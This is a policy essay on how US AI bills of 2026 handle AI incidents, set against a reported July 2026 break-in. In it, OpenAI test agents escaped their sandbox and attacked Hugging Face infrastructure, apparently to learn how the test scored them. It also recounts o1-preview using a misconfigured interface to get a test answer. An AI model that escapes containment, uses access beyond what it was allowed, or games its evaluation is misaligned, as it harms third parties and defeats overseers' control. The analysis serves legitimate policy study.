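In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. In August, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test scored them.

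A smaller failure of the same kind had been public for almost two years. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that, during a hacking test of its o1-preview model, the program the model was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface on the machine hosting the test and used it to get the answer. The model did no damage, but the report showed that a model under test could use parts of a computer that the testers had not meant to make available.

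The federal drafts dealt with such failures only partly. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the Great American AI Act would have made the largest developers publish safety plans, report critical incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act took over that draft's provisions on frontier models. Its text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters can have had little time to react.

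| Bill | Main duties | Would it have covered the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced 23 July | Keep the ability to stop a system; report incidents within 15 days | Probably not, because the model was unreleased and the break-in began in a test |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced 23 July | Publish safety plans; accept outside audits; report incidents within 72 hours | Probably, as a loss of control that the company had to report |
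| Stop Rogue AI Act, announced 9 September | Federal guidelines on tracking and controlling agents | Only if OpenAI had followed the guidelines |

The FRONTIER Act addresses models that companies use internally. In the version that the U.S. House of Representatives received, an incident report has to state whether internal use was involved, and the larger developers must summarise the risks of such use every three months. But one of the bill's cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, thought it should be clearer about keeping models inside their test environments. He said on 24 August that containment was "assumed in the bill", and that he would try to add explicit guidelines (Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026)). He had not yet settled on any wording and was still asking for advice on how to write it.

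An explicit duty would not have prevented the break-in. Even if Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act on the day the June draft came out, developers would have had a year to put their safety plans into effect. The reporting rule would have made little difference either, because OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and told the public the next day. The rule might have mattered more in the Medicare breach, which OpenAI was slow to report to Australia, if that breach counted as a loss of control.

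The AI Kill Switch Act provides stronger evidence of a gap. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they attacked another company, but it would be harder to argue that OpenAI was offering the unreleased model to customers.

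The bill's sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, are among the members who understand the technology best. They introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so they probably wrote most of it earlier. Exempting tests also makes sense, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and nobody needs a report each time they succeed. Still, Broadband Breakfast described the same limits four months later, when Lieu was asking Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year. Industry may have preferred a narrow bill, but there is no evidence that it asked for this exemption. Most likely, the sponsors pictured a released product going wrong and didn't revise the text after a different kind of accident.

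Party and procedure explain the FRONTIER Act's lack of progress much better than ignorance does. The June draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so its drafters split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Subramanyam had wanted a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act that month, but the House left to campaign first (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the lead sponsor, then hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

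Before the summer break, the bill's authors had needed only seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into a formal bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post by an admirer of the bill. Their hardest problem was whether to override state laws. Critics of the June draft had called it "a giveaway to the AI industry", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

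After the Democrats won the House, Lori Trahan, the bill's other main author, began rewriting it. Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that she might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would let stricter state laws stand, widen incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models. None of the reported changes would require developers to contain models during testing. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later. The bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by 3 January 2027, and Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is then in line to chair the committee that handles it (Keith 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*).

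### Which gaps have the strongest evidence

The strongest evidence that a knowledge gap changed an outcome concerns misjudging the pace of progress. The Commission left general-purpose models out of its draft when they already existed but seemed unimportant, and much the same group of politicians wrote rules for them after seeing how quickly they were spreading. The ban on state laws adds little to this evidence, since its supporters may have wanted it to last ten years precisely because they expected fast progress.

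The second gap is ignorance of how systems fail. The Kill Switch Act's exemption and Subramanyam's remark both concern the exact point at which the July break-in began, and neither party affiliation nor money explains the omission well. So far this gap has affected only bills that Congress hasn't passed, so better wording would have made no difference to anyone in 2026.

Officials' limited ability to verify what companies do is harder to rank. The test counts a gap only when officials overlooked a public fact, so it never counts this one, even when it does serious harm. American officials could not establish how many restricted chips DeepSeek had, and the Australian government could not detect a breach of its own portal. Better information might well have changed decisions in both cases, but the evidence for that is indirect. Verification therefore ranks third, though it could prove to be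 the most important of the four.

The evidence is weakest that misunderstanding what current models can do affected decisions. Officials misread R1's cost, but lobbying and trade talks seem to have decided which chips Nvidia could sell. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, officials began to act within days, and the White House turned towards testing within weeks. This shows that news of a capability can change policy quickly, but such a fast response isn't evidence of a harmful gap.
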